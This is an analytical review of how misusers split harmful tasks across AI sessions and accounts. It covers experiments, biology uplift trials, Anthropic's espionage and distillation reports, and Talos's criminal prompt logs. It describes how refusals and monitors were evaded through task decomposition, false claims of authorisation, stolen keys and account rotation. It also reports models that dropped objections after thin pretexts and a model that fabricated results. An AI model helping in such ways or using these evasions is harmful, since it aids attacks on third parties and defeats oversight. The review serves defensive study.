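The experiment by Russinovich and colleagues is the most careful attempt to measure how much splitting a task helps a misuser. A "local" model, which runs on the misuser's own computer and no longer refuses anything, carries out the harmful task. It can send narrow technical questions to a stronger commercial model, the "consultant". Each question goes to a new session, so the consultant never receives the overall goal or its own earlier answers.

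For cybersecurity tasks, the researchers compared four conditions:

- **Direct access.** The commercial model receives the whole task, with only its provider's usual safeguards. If it can't solve the task, it has no relevant ability to pass on.
- **Direct access under a strict policy.** The commercial model receives the whole task and an added instruction to refuse offensive work. A refusal confirms that the policy withholds this ability.
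- **Local model with scaffolding.** The local model works without a consultant but has scaffolding, which is software that keeps notes, runs commands and helps it recover from errors. If it succeeds, it didn't need the commercial model.
- **Local model with scaffolding and a consultant.** Everything stays the same except that the local model can now ask questions. The strict policy applies to every answer.

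A task became a candidate only if the commercial model solved it with direct access, refused it under the strict policy, and the local model failed it with scaffolding alone. Uplift was then

U = candidates solved with a consultant / all candidates

Scaffolding can't explain a success here, because the local model failed with the same scaffolding. The commercial model's willingness to do the whole task can't explain it either, because that model refused the whole task under the same policy. In each condition, a model had up to three attempts at a task.

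The tasks came from two existing benchmarks with automatic grading. CyBench consists of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. BountyBench uses known vulnerabilities in real software, and an attack counts only if it works on the vulnerable version and fails after the official fix. The table gives the number of candidates solved for each local model.

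| Local model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Claude Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The results depended heavily on the local model, and evidently not every local model has the skill to combine harmless parts. Gemma-4-31B and Muse-Glimmer-30B are about the same size and had access to the same consultants, yet Muse solved none of its BountyBench candidates. On one task that the researchers examined closely, Gemma asked three questions, tested each answer and built a working attack. Muse asked as many as 27 questions in a single attempt. It repeatedly asked the consultant to read files that only Muse could open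 and returned to points that earlier answers had settled.

The samples are very small. The standard 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 79% for 8 out of 14, and about 45% to 94% for 7 out of 9. The figures also don't show that Opus is the better consultant, because the two commercial models have different sets of candidates.

Luck may also have inflated the results. Suppose a local model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt without help. About half the time, it will fail three attempts in a row, which makes the task a candidate. It then has a 49% chance of solving the task in three more attempts, even if the consultant contributes nothing. A second unaided run on the candidates would measure this effect, but the design doesn't include one. Muse's zero out of 35 on BountyBench suggests that extra attempts alone solve few tasks there, at least for that model, but the effect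 could be larger on CyBench.

The strict policy is also artificial. Under its provider's usual safeguards, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks when the researchers gave it each task whole, so nobody would have needed to split those 32. The experiment is better read as a model of what could happen with tasks that a provider actually refuses to help with.

### The biology results

Biology is closer to that situation, since GPT-5.5 consistently blocked direct requests. The researchers couldn't measure what the commercial model would have done without safeguards, so they couldn't select candidates as before. Instead, they compared the quality of written plans for eight steps of a hypothetical biological attack. A human expert designed a 100-point rubric for each step, and another model, Grok-4.3, scored the plans. Gemma-4-31B was the local model throughout.

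| Condition | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma alone | 62.3 |
| Gemma with scaffolding | 75.3 |
| Gemma with scaffolding and GPT-5.5 | 83.1 |
| Gemma with scaffolding and Grok-4.3 | 83.1 |

The scaffolding accounted for 13.0 of the 20.8 points gained, and the consultant for only 7.8. Comparing the first and last rows would have overstated the commercial model's contribution almost threefold. The scaffolding also gave Gemma context from the scoring rubric, so some of the 13.0 points may reflect information about what the judge rewarded. This doesn't affect the consultant's 7.8 points, because Gemma had the same context with and without the consultant.

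Consultation helped most with steps that resemble ordinary laboratory science. For reverse genetics, a technique for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, GPT-5.5's help raised the mean from 75.7 to 89.3. For the one step about releasing an agent, the mean didn't improve (78.1 without GPT-5.5 and 77.8 with it). OpenAI's classifiers tended to block more of Gemma's questions in the steps with little uplift, which suggests that message-level filters help somewhat when the questions reveal the purpose. Blocking can't be the whole explanation, because Grok-4.3, which has no comparably strict filter for biology, added less than a point at the release step.

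Grok-4.3 was both a judge and a consultant, so it might have favoured answers it had helped to produce. The identical averages for the two consultants make a strong bias of this kind unlikely. More generally, model judges may not score the way experts would. In *FUSE* (2026), a study of tests for dangerous capabilities, a model judge rated the harm in 50 responses 18.4 points higher on average than three experts in chemical and biological safety did. Its ranking of the responses agreed only moderately with theirs (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement).

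The judge in *FUSE* exaggerated least where the experts considered the content most harmful. Unlike a constant error, this doesn't cancel out when two conditions are compared. It compresses the top of the scale, so a measured gain of 7.8 points could correspond to a larger gain on an expert's scale. It is unknown whether Grok-4.3 has the same tendency with these rubrics.

### From benchmark scores to real harm

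Even a perfectly scored benchmark may not measure the ability to do harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers safety tests of an AI model called Beam, describes success at capture-the-flag puzzles as necessary but not sufficient evidence of real offensive uplift. The puzzles are isolated from the internet, and nobody is defending the target. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that CyBench and similar tests do not estimate real-world risk from autonomous attacks. BountyBench comes closer because it uses real software, but it gives the attacker a report describing the vulnerability, so it doesn't test whether the attacker could find it.

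The success rates in the splitting experiments measure how often misuse gets past refusals and ordinary filters, not every kind of monitoring. Most of these experiments don't test a stateful monitor like the one Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues proposed. The paper by Liao and colleagues is an exception, since it also tests a defence that searches other sessions for requests with the same hidden goal and has a classifier judge them together with the new request.

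In biology, researchers have directly measured how much language models help people, and the results depend heavily on the kind of task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, some for many hours. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better still, so the novices weren't getting as much from them as they could have.

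*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much language models help novices with work in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that model a reverse genetics workflow. Half had only the internet, and half could also use leading language models with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

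With so few successes in either group, the trial can't rule out a moderate effect. People with language models got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean they made success less likely, to 2.62 times. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

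Reverse genetics is also the step where Russinovich and colleagues measured one of their largest gains in the quality of written plans. But a better plan evidently doesn't guarantee that a beginner can carry it out. Participants in the laboratory trial struggled to get correct genetic sequences and materials from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The gap between planning and execution should be much smaller for cybercrime, where an agent can often run the code itself.

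Neither human study tested split-task misuse. The laboratory participants could ask their questions openly, with no safety classifier to block them. A beginner who split the task and had to disguise the purpose of every question would presumably get less help from models of the same strength, so the trial is more likely to overestimate than underestimate the uplift for such a person.

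## Split-task misuse in real cases

The best-documented case of split-task misuse outside a laboratory is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the attacks succeeded, and VentureBeat puts the number at four.

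### How the campaign divided the work

The group ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside its own attack software. A human operator chose a target. The software then had the attack broken into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave each job to a separate Claude agent. According to Anthropic, each job looked legitimate in isolation. The attackers' software tracked progress and combined results from different sessions. In Glukhov and colleagues' terms, Claude supplied the parts for a structure that came from the attackers. Claude also did some of the splitting, though, and those sessions presumably contained more than one job.

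Splitting the work into small tasks wasn't enough on its own. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms and described the work as defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude's help. The operators needed a pretext because many of the tasks didn't look harmless even on their own. Few people have an everyday reason to break into a database, but security firms do it for clients, with much the same tools, in penetration tests.

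The owner's permission separates a penetration test from a crime, and nothing in the text of a request can prove that permission was given. Reading all the parts together might not resolve the question either, since a genuine test also proceeds from scanning to breaking in. Thirty unrelated targets in several countries would be much harder to explain as a genuine test.

### How much of the work Claude did

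Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve a break-in or decide which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that one operator with Claude could do the work of a ten-person team (*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

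The percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of activity, without defining a unit of work. It also seems to leave out the attack software, which people had to build first. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called building this software the hardest part of the whole system. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

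At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first announced a rate of thousands per second and corrected it the next day.) No person types that fast, so the rate is a useful behaviour signal, but it shows only that software is sending the requests. Companies that run many Claude agents for ordinary programming presumably produce similar rates.

### From one alert to many accounts

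The attackers spread the work over many accounts, which handled parts of the attacks on different targets, and they hid where their traffic came from. According to Graham's testimony, Anthropic runs classifiers for cyberattacks, along with YARA rules, which flag data that matches patterns written by security analysts. The company caught the attackers after one of its automated systems raised an alert and human investigators took over.

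This happened within two weeks of the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm. Over the next ten days, the investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. They used Claude to help analyse the huge amount of data.

Anthropic's report adds that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. That suggests accumulated evidence, rather than one revealing message, triggered the alert, but the report doesn't identify the system that raised it or how much history that system could access. It also doesn't explain how the investigators linked the accounts.

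The company has been more open about why it blamed a Chinese group. Klein pointed to infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese operations, and to targets that fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked roughly from nine to six, took lunch breaks, had weekends off, and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Such evidence could help link accounts whose requests have nothing in common, although working hours alone are weak evidence because millions of honest users keep the same schedule.

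### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as internet addresses) that let other defenders recognise the same attacker. He also pointed out that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

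Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated compared with standard tools. A real attack has no control group against which to measure that uplift. Other researchers suspected a marketing motive, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

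Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model over a private one, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. Graham offered Congress a simpler explanation, which was that the group used an American model because American models were the best. (The same explanation supported his case for restricting exports of AI chips to China.)

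There is little independent confirmation of the campaign. Its entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, compiles published reports and adds no new evidence. Beaumont, Easterly and Saade questioned how new, autonomous and effective the attacks were, but none of them disputed that the attackers had divided up the work.

### Logs from criminals' own machines

Better evidence on that point comes from outside the AI companies. In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study of prompt logs, the records that coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on a user's computer. Criminals had exposed the files online by mistake, as Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Some of the material included long conversations, but in other cases Talos had only the instructions someone had written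 for an AI tool and the resulting software and data.

Talos found people splitting risky work across sessions and files, and judged this effective. It doesn't report the number of logs or how many times splitting occurred, so readers can't calculate a rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* leads with splitting, but Talos emphasizes simpler methods more. Most of the time, the user claimed to have permission. Claiming to own the target was among the most common approaches, and calling the work a hacking competition or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws) also often worked.

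The most elaborate case of splitting was Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran attacks from start to finish without a human operator. It divided each operation among more than a dozen specialised agents, with 15 playbooks for different stages, and no agent had the full objective. Talos found a series of successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that any model had refused.

Hephaestus is the closest real counterpart to the DecompBench experiments, except that nobody ran the same attacks as unsplit tasks for comparison. Splitting may have prevented refusals, but other models in the logs accepted a claim of permission without evidence, so the models behind Hephaestus might also have cooperated with a simpler design.

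Talos attributes the weakness of these guardrails mainly to the overlap between crime and legitimate security work. Biasini said that setting limits is difficult because models have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. A model generally can't check who owns a server, and its refusals in the logs were inconsistent. In some sessions with one operator, the AI tool refused to attack a live website without written authorisation and declined to build a form for stealing passwords. In others, it helped the same operator with password attacks after a brief claim of ownership.

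Some refusals came too late. One person asked a model for a tool to test home networks against floods of traffic, and the model built it. The model objected more and more as the conversation revealed what the tool was for, but by then the tool worked and the user apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Another user switched to a model without safeguards after the first one refused.

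Novices ended up with crude tools that they couldn't improve, while experienced attackers built sophisticated ones. That fits the experiments by Russinovich and colleagues, in which some local models made far better use of a consultant's answers than others.

The logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, and more careful criminals may split tasks more often or more skilfully. The logs also show when a model refused, but little about what the provider did, such as whether it was investigating the account at the time or banned it later. Talos's conclusion therefore applies to refusal training and message-blocking filters, and much less to account review.

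### What 832 banned accounts reveal

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found them through automated safeguards and human investigation. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to techniques in the MITRE catalogue. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage.

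The espionage group had a risk score of 100, yet its list of techniques looked ordinary. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across the whole sample, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (0.27).

According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out because it used an agent to chain the stages of an attack together. A monitor that only counted suspicious techniques would have placed the group among dozens of medium-risk users, even with access to its full record. Anthropic is now developing signals for multistep autonomous activity.

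Most users in the sample wanted help with preparation. About two-thirds (560) used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of that gap probably exists because the scoring gives such activities more weight.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. For it to explain the whole rise, with no change in the real mix of users, riskier accounts would have had to become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones. For example, Anthropic might have caught 20% of both groups in the first half, then 50% of the riskier accounts and still 20% of the others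 in the second.

That would be a large improvement, but it is possible. Anthropic expanded its detection systems after it discovered the espionage campaign, around the middle of the period. Account selection could also have affected the result, since the study includes only accounts with enough detail to classify.

The study also doesn't measure how common splitting is, because MITRE's categories describe what attackers do to their victims, not how they get a model to help. The researchers use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, but the espionage group alone had many accounts, so 832 shouldn't be read as a count of people.

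### When splitting is just good engineering

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company chose them for being notable rather than typical. In several of the cyber cases, attackers divided their work among agents, as the espionage group had done.

One Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations. A lead agent divided the work of studying targets and exploring networks among many other agents working in parallel. The group saved target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions, so a new session could continue from where the last one stopped.

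Programmers split legitimate projects among agents in much the same way, because it is faster. A monitor therefore can't treat splitting as a sign of misuse, and a filter can miss the overall task even when nobody is trying to hide it.

Google has found that malware can also request the parts itself. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, testified at the same hearing as Graham that some malware now uses a language model to write malicious functions during an attack, instead of carrying all its code from the start. A request for one function may look like an ordinary programming question, and the model's provider may never examine the malware that shows what the function is for.

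The September report also shows that a monitor may have little time to act. One attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Detecting the attacker two weeks later could protect later victims, but it would be too late to protect that company.

### Misuse hidden in someone else's account

Several of the attackers used other customers' accounts by stealing their API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use a model and bill the customer. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software rotated between keys and mixed its requests with those of the rightful owners. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to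 attack other organisations.

Stolen keys make misuse harder to detect from an account's history, because the history mixes the attacker's requests with those of the legitimate user, who may have made most of them. An attacker who rotates between stolen keys also leaves only part of the attack in each account. If a monitor does flag an account, blocking it cuts off a company that is also a victim.

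Anthropic's report says little about how the company first noticed most of the cyber cases. It does say that investigators attributed several sets of ShinyHunters accounts to one operation because the sets shared methods and aims, even though each had its own tools. In a separate case, a tip from other researchers led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation.

This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several cases, which partly addresses Beaumont's complaint. One case also has partial support from Microsoft, which in July 2026 described the same method of stealing data and delivering malware. Microsoft's description supports the account of the attack more than the account of Claude's role in it.

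### How much misuse goes undetected

None of these cases shows how much misuse goes undetected. For instance, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may be the reason, but Fable only became available late in the period covered, and a company's records look the same whether no misuse happened or nobody noticed it.

Providers also choose which cases to publish. They may publicize dramatic cases that advertise their model's power and their own vigilance, and keep embarrassing failures private. Each provider can observe only its own service. Anthropic suggested that the espionage campaign probably reflected patterns across all leading models, but it had data only on Claude. The Talos logs are better evidence for that claim because they come from several companies' tools.

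Logs from outside could also help measure recall. If Talos had identified 50 Claude accounts used for crime, and Anthropic had already banned 20 of them (both numbers are invented), that would suggest a recall of about 40% for users of this kind. The Talos study doesn't make this comparison, and such an estimate would probably be too high, because criminals who leave their logs exposed are likely to be easier for a provider to catch.

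## Harm from volume, repetition and timing

Some outputs do little harm individually, even when everyone knows their purpose, but cause damage when there are thousands of them or they all arrive at once. One fake product review barely moves a rating, and one unwanted email takes a second to delete. Split tasks are different because their parts look harmless only to someone who doesn't know their purpose. If Anthropic had known what the espionage group wanted, it would have refused even one network scan.

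High volume alone doesn't put a case in this group. Anthropic's September report describes a set of dating apps whose users paid to exchange messages with matches, most of whom were Claude playing a character. The characters sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and no single exchange revealed the deception. But each conversation could cost a deceived person money, so anyone who knew the purpose would have objected to the first one, and the volume only multiplied that harm.

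### Three harm curves

Volume causes harm in at least three ways. It can use up a shared resource, such as the working hours of people who have to read whatever arrives. It can make one operator look like a crowd of people who independently agree. It can also let someone extract something valuable bit by bit, as when a company copies a competitor's AI model by collecting millions of its answers.

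The harm H grows with the number of outputs n in a different way for each. In idealised form:

- **Shared resource (steady growth):** H = cn, where c is the harm from one output, too small for any filter to act on.
- **False agreement (threshold):** H = 0 until n reaches a threshold T, and M from then on.
- **Extraction (diminishing returns):** H = M(1 − e^(−n/k)), where M is the most that anyone could extract and k sets how quickly the returns shrink.

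The table uses invented values (c = 1, M = 100, T = 60 and k = 20).

| Outputs | Steady growth | Threshold | Diminishing returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 39 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 71 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 92 |
| 75 | 75 | 100 | 98 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Suppose a limit on use cuts the volume from 100 to 50. Harm falls by half on the first curve, to zero on the second, and only from 99 to 92 on the third. A weaker limit that cuts the volume to 75 reduces harm by a quarter on the first curve but not on the second. Real cases are less regular than these curves, and some of the evidence for their shapes is weak.

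### Exhausting a shared resource

Cisco Talos collected criminals' prompt logs, including five sessions in which someone used an AI coding tool to build a bulk-mail system. The operator had tens of millions of contact records and wanted to know which addresses still worked. The system was designed to send each address one bland notice about a privacy policy and to count the mailbox as active if the notice was delivered. Working addresses were worth more for later campaigns.

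One such notice does almost no harm to its recipient. But one of the operator's lists had 20 million records, and if 20 million people each spend three seconds on a notice, they lose almost 17,000 hours in total. The notice was also misleading, because many recipients had never had an account with the sender. The AI tool objected to this, but dropped the objection when the operator claimed that all the recipients were former users.

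The real damage was probably much smaller, because the system queued far more mail than it could deliver and Gmail began to limit the flow of messages that failed an authentication check. The AI tool also drafted a campaign that used a political rivalry in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu to promote a mobile game, but the logs don't show that anyone sent it.

Hardly any of these emails passed through the AI model. It wrote the software and helped with the wording, and a mail server made the copies. A limit on requests to the model would therefore have had little effect on the number of emails. Gmail could count the messages it received, and it slowed them down.

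Curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices, and a small team maintains it. The project used to pay a bounty to people who reported security flaws. During 2025, a growing number of worthless reports written with AI used up the maintainers' limited time, and the project closed the bounty at the start of February 2026.

Before that, the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, had tried to discourage the people who sent them. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he added a form on which reporters had to declare whether they had used AI. That worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because banned reporters could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only a little.

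Then the junk stopped and the reports got better. In March, curl returned to HackerOne, its earlier reporting platform, still without rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026). *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of reports that described a real vulnerability at 15% to 16%, at least as high as before the flood of AI-generated reports, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs. Ending the payments may have helped, but maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend, which suggests that better AI tools were the main cause.

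The better reports also arrived faster. By May curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). Somebody has to check each claim and judge its importance. A real flaw also needs a patch, a search for when the bug first appeared and a public advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this work and thought he might soon have to cut his hours. A perfect filter for worthless reports would have solved curl's problem in 2025, but it would have helped little in 2026 because most of the new reports deserved to be read.

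Timing made the work harder. In May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. Suppose a team can handle two reports a day and normally gets one. A burst of 18 extra reports keeps it behind for 18 days, while the same 18 spread over 18 days would cause no backlog. If reports keep arriving faster than the team can handle them, the backlog keeps growing. The hours of work increase in proportion to the number of reports, but the strain on the team rises more steeply once its capacity runs out.

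In July the curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg wrote in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026) that this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The team rested and returned to neglected work, and no emergency interrupted the break, although he couldn't yet tell whether attackers had gained an advantage. The pause also delayed repairs. In October curl was preparing to fix 22 vulnerabilities in a single release, including one it rated high in severity.

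When harm grows in proportion to the number of outputs, even a limit that some outputs get past is useful, because each output it stops saves about the same amount of work. A rate limit can also help without rejecting anything. Curl, for example, could have accepted all 18 reports at two a day.

### Faking independent agreement

Twenty strangers who reach the same conclusion separately are better evidence for it than one. But if one operator is behind all twenty, they should count as one endorsement at most. A reader who doesn't know about the operator may count them as twenty, which is the same mistake as a monitor treating a chemistry student's run of similar questions as independent evidence.

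*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "synthetic consensus". It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. One operator could run thousands of such personas. Older systems for catching fake accounts looked for similar behaviour across accounts, which a swarm could avoid.

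The article, published in *Science*, presents the harms to democracy as conditional. In its historical example, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a campaign on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that human labour limited the campaign's speed and size, and that AI can remove this limit. They also point out that the agency wanted to spread distrust, so a lack of effect on votes doesn't prove that it failed.

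Campaigns that used AI have also mostly struggled to find an audience. Anthropic describes nine influence operations, which are covert efforts to shape public opinion. It rated eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six. It put one operation in category one, three in category two, three in category three and one in category four. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement.

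A French advertising agency used Claude to supply content for about 70 fake news sites, which had matching accounts on X and more than 250 other accounts to comment on the stories. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people seem to have responded. The timing of the articles revealed that the supposedly independent sites were coordinated. One day in September 2025, they published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

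Many of the articles in these campaigns contained invented claims, which can each do harm alone. A campaign in Kenya is a clearer example of the volume mechanism. Its operator asked Claude for posts in batches of 50, many of them praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Any one of these posts could be a citizen's sincere opinion. The operator also used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic found no sign that the posts reached real people.

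The operation in category four broadcast every day through a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material, which suggests that these operators lacked listeners more than they lacked text. This evidence is biased, however, because Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience and can't observe what happens on other platforms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risk in Africa, describes the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched".

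Most campaigns would have low reach if fake agreement worked only above some threshold volume, but also if it rarely worked at any volume. A better test is a decision that a crowd might change, such as a vote. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution agency considered fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It normally gets a handful of public comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 against this plan, sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. The board rejected the plan 7 to 5, so two members could have reversed the result by changing sides.

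Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that GovTech ran as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The agency's security staff had contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages. With only five replies, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Canary Media reports that environmental and health groups have since asked officials to investigate.

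The case is suggestive at best. Nobody outside the company has established how it used AI, and its chief executive says it contacted more than half a million people to get these messages. The board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments opposed the plan, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost.

If the emails did matter, a moderate limit on their number would probably have changed nothing, since 10,000 objections are still overwhelming when the usual number is five. A limit of one comment per person would also have failed if each message carried a different name. The board needed to know how many people had really written. When harm depends on volume passing a threshold, checking who is behind the messages can therefore do more than capping how many each account sends.

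### Copying a model from its answers

In distillation, developers train one AI model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). Suppose the teacher answers a question x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student to reduce

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Here p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, so L shrinks as the student gets better at predicting the teacher's output. One answer changes the student very little, but millions can transfer much of the teacher's skill, especially if they include its step-by-step reasoning. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

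Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, or training their own models on its outputs, without permission. One example of the kind of prompt they used asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar. Anthropic treats the prompt as a sign of distillation only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some requests from DeepSeek, one of the three companies, had Claude grade answers instead of writing them, so that the grades could guide another model's training.

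In September, Anthropic described further campaigns. The table gives its counts, which are minimums for exchanges.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | 150,000 | No separate count |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | 13 million | No separate count |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
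| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | No count |

The three February campaigns used about 24,000 accounts in total. The later campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times as many as the February campaigns, but this is an imperfect measure of growth because the periods differ and Anthropic had improved its detection in the meantime. Some of the exchanges also came from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers, because those companies passed customer requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot saved at least some of Claude's answers for training.

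Spreading the traffic across many accounts made each one look ordinary. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 per account, as many as a company with busy coding agents might send. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through its 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. A limit that low would cut off most of a provider's honest users. SenseTime, another Chinese company, got part of its data without using accounts, by buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

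Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That is consistent with diminishing returns but doesn't prove them. Alibaba presumably kept collecting because more answers were still useful or because they cost it little. A new model also gives copiers something new to collect. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

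Banning a copier late achieves little when returns diminish. Suppose k is 10 million exchanges (an invented figure) and the copier collects 3 million a day. It would have 45% of what it could ever extract after two days, and 98.5% after two weeks. At half that rate, it would still have 88% after two weeks.

A provider can do more by making each answer less useful for training. If that raised k tenfold, two weeks at the full rate would yield only 34%. Anthropic does this to some extent by having Claude show a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, though honest customers also get less detail as a result.

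### Whether copying is a safety harm

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells access to the model that its competitors were copying. It argues that the copying is also dangerous because a student model doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards, so abilities that Anthropic restricts could reach hostile governments or, through a freely downloadable model, anyone. The company also says that in its research, distillation helped a student gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contained little about either, but it gives no figures. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to support restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy it already favoured.

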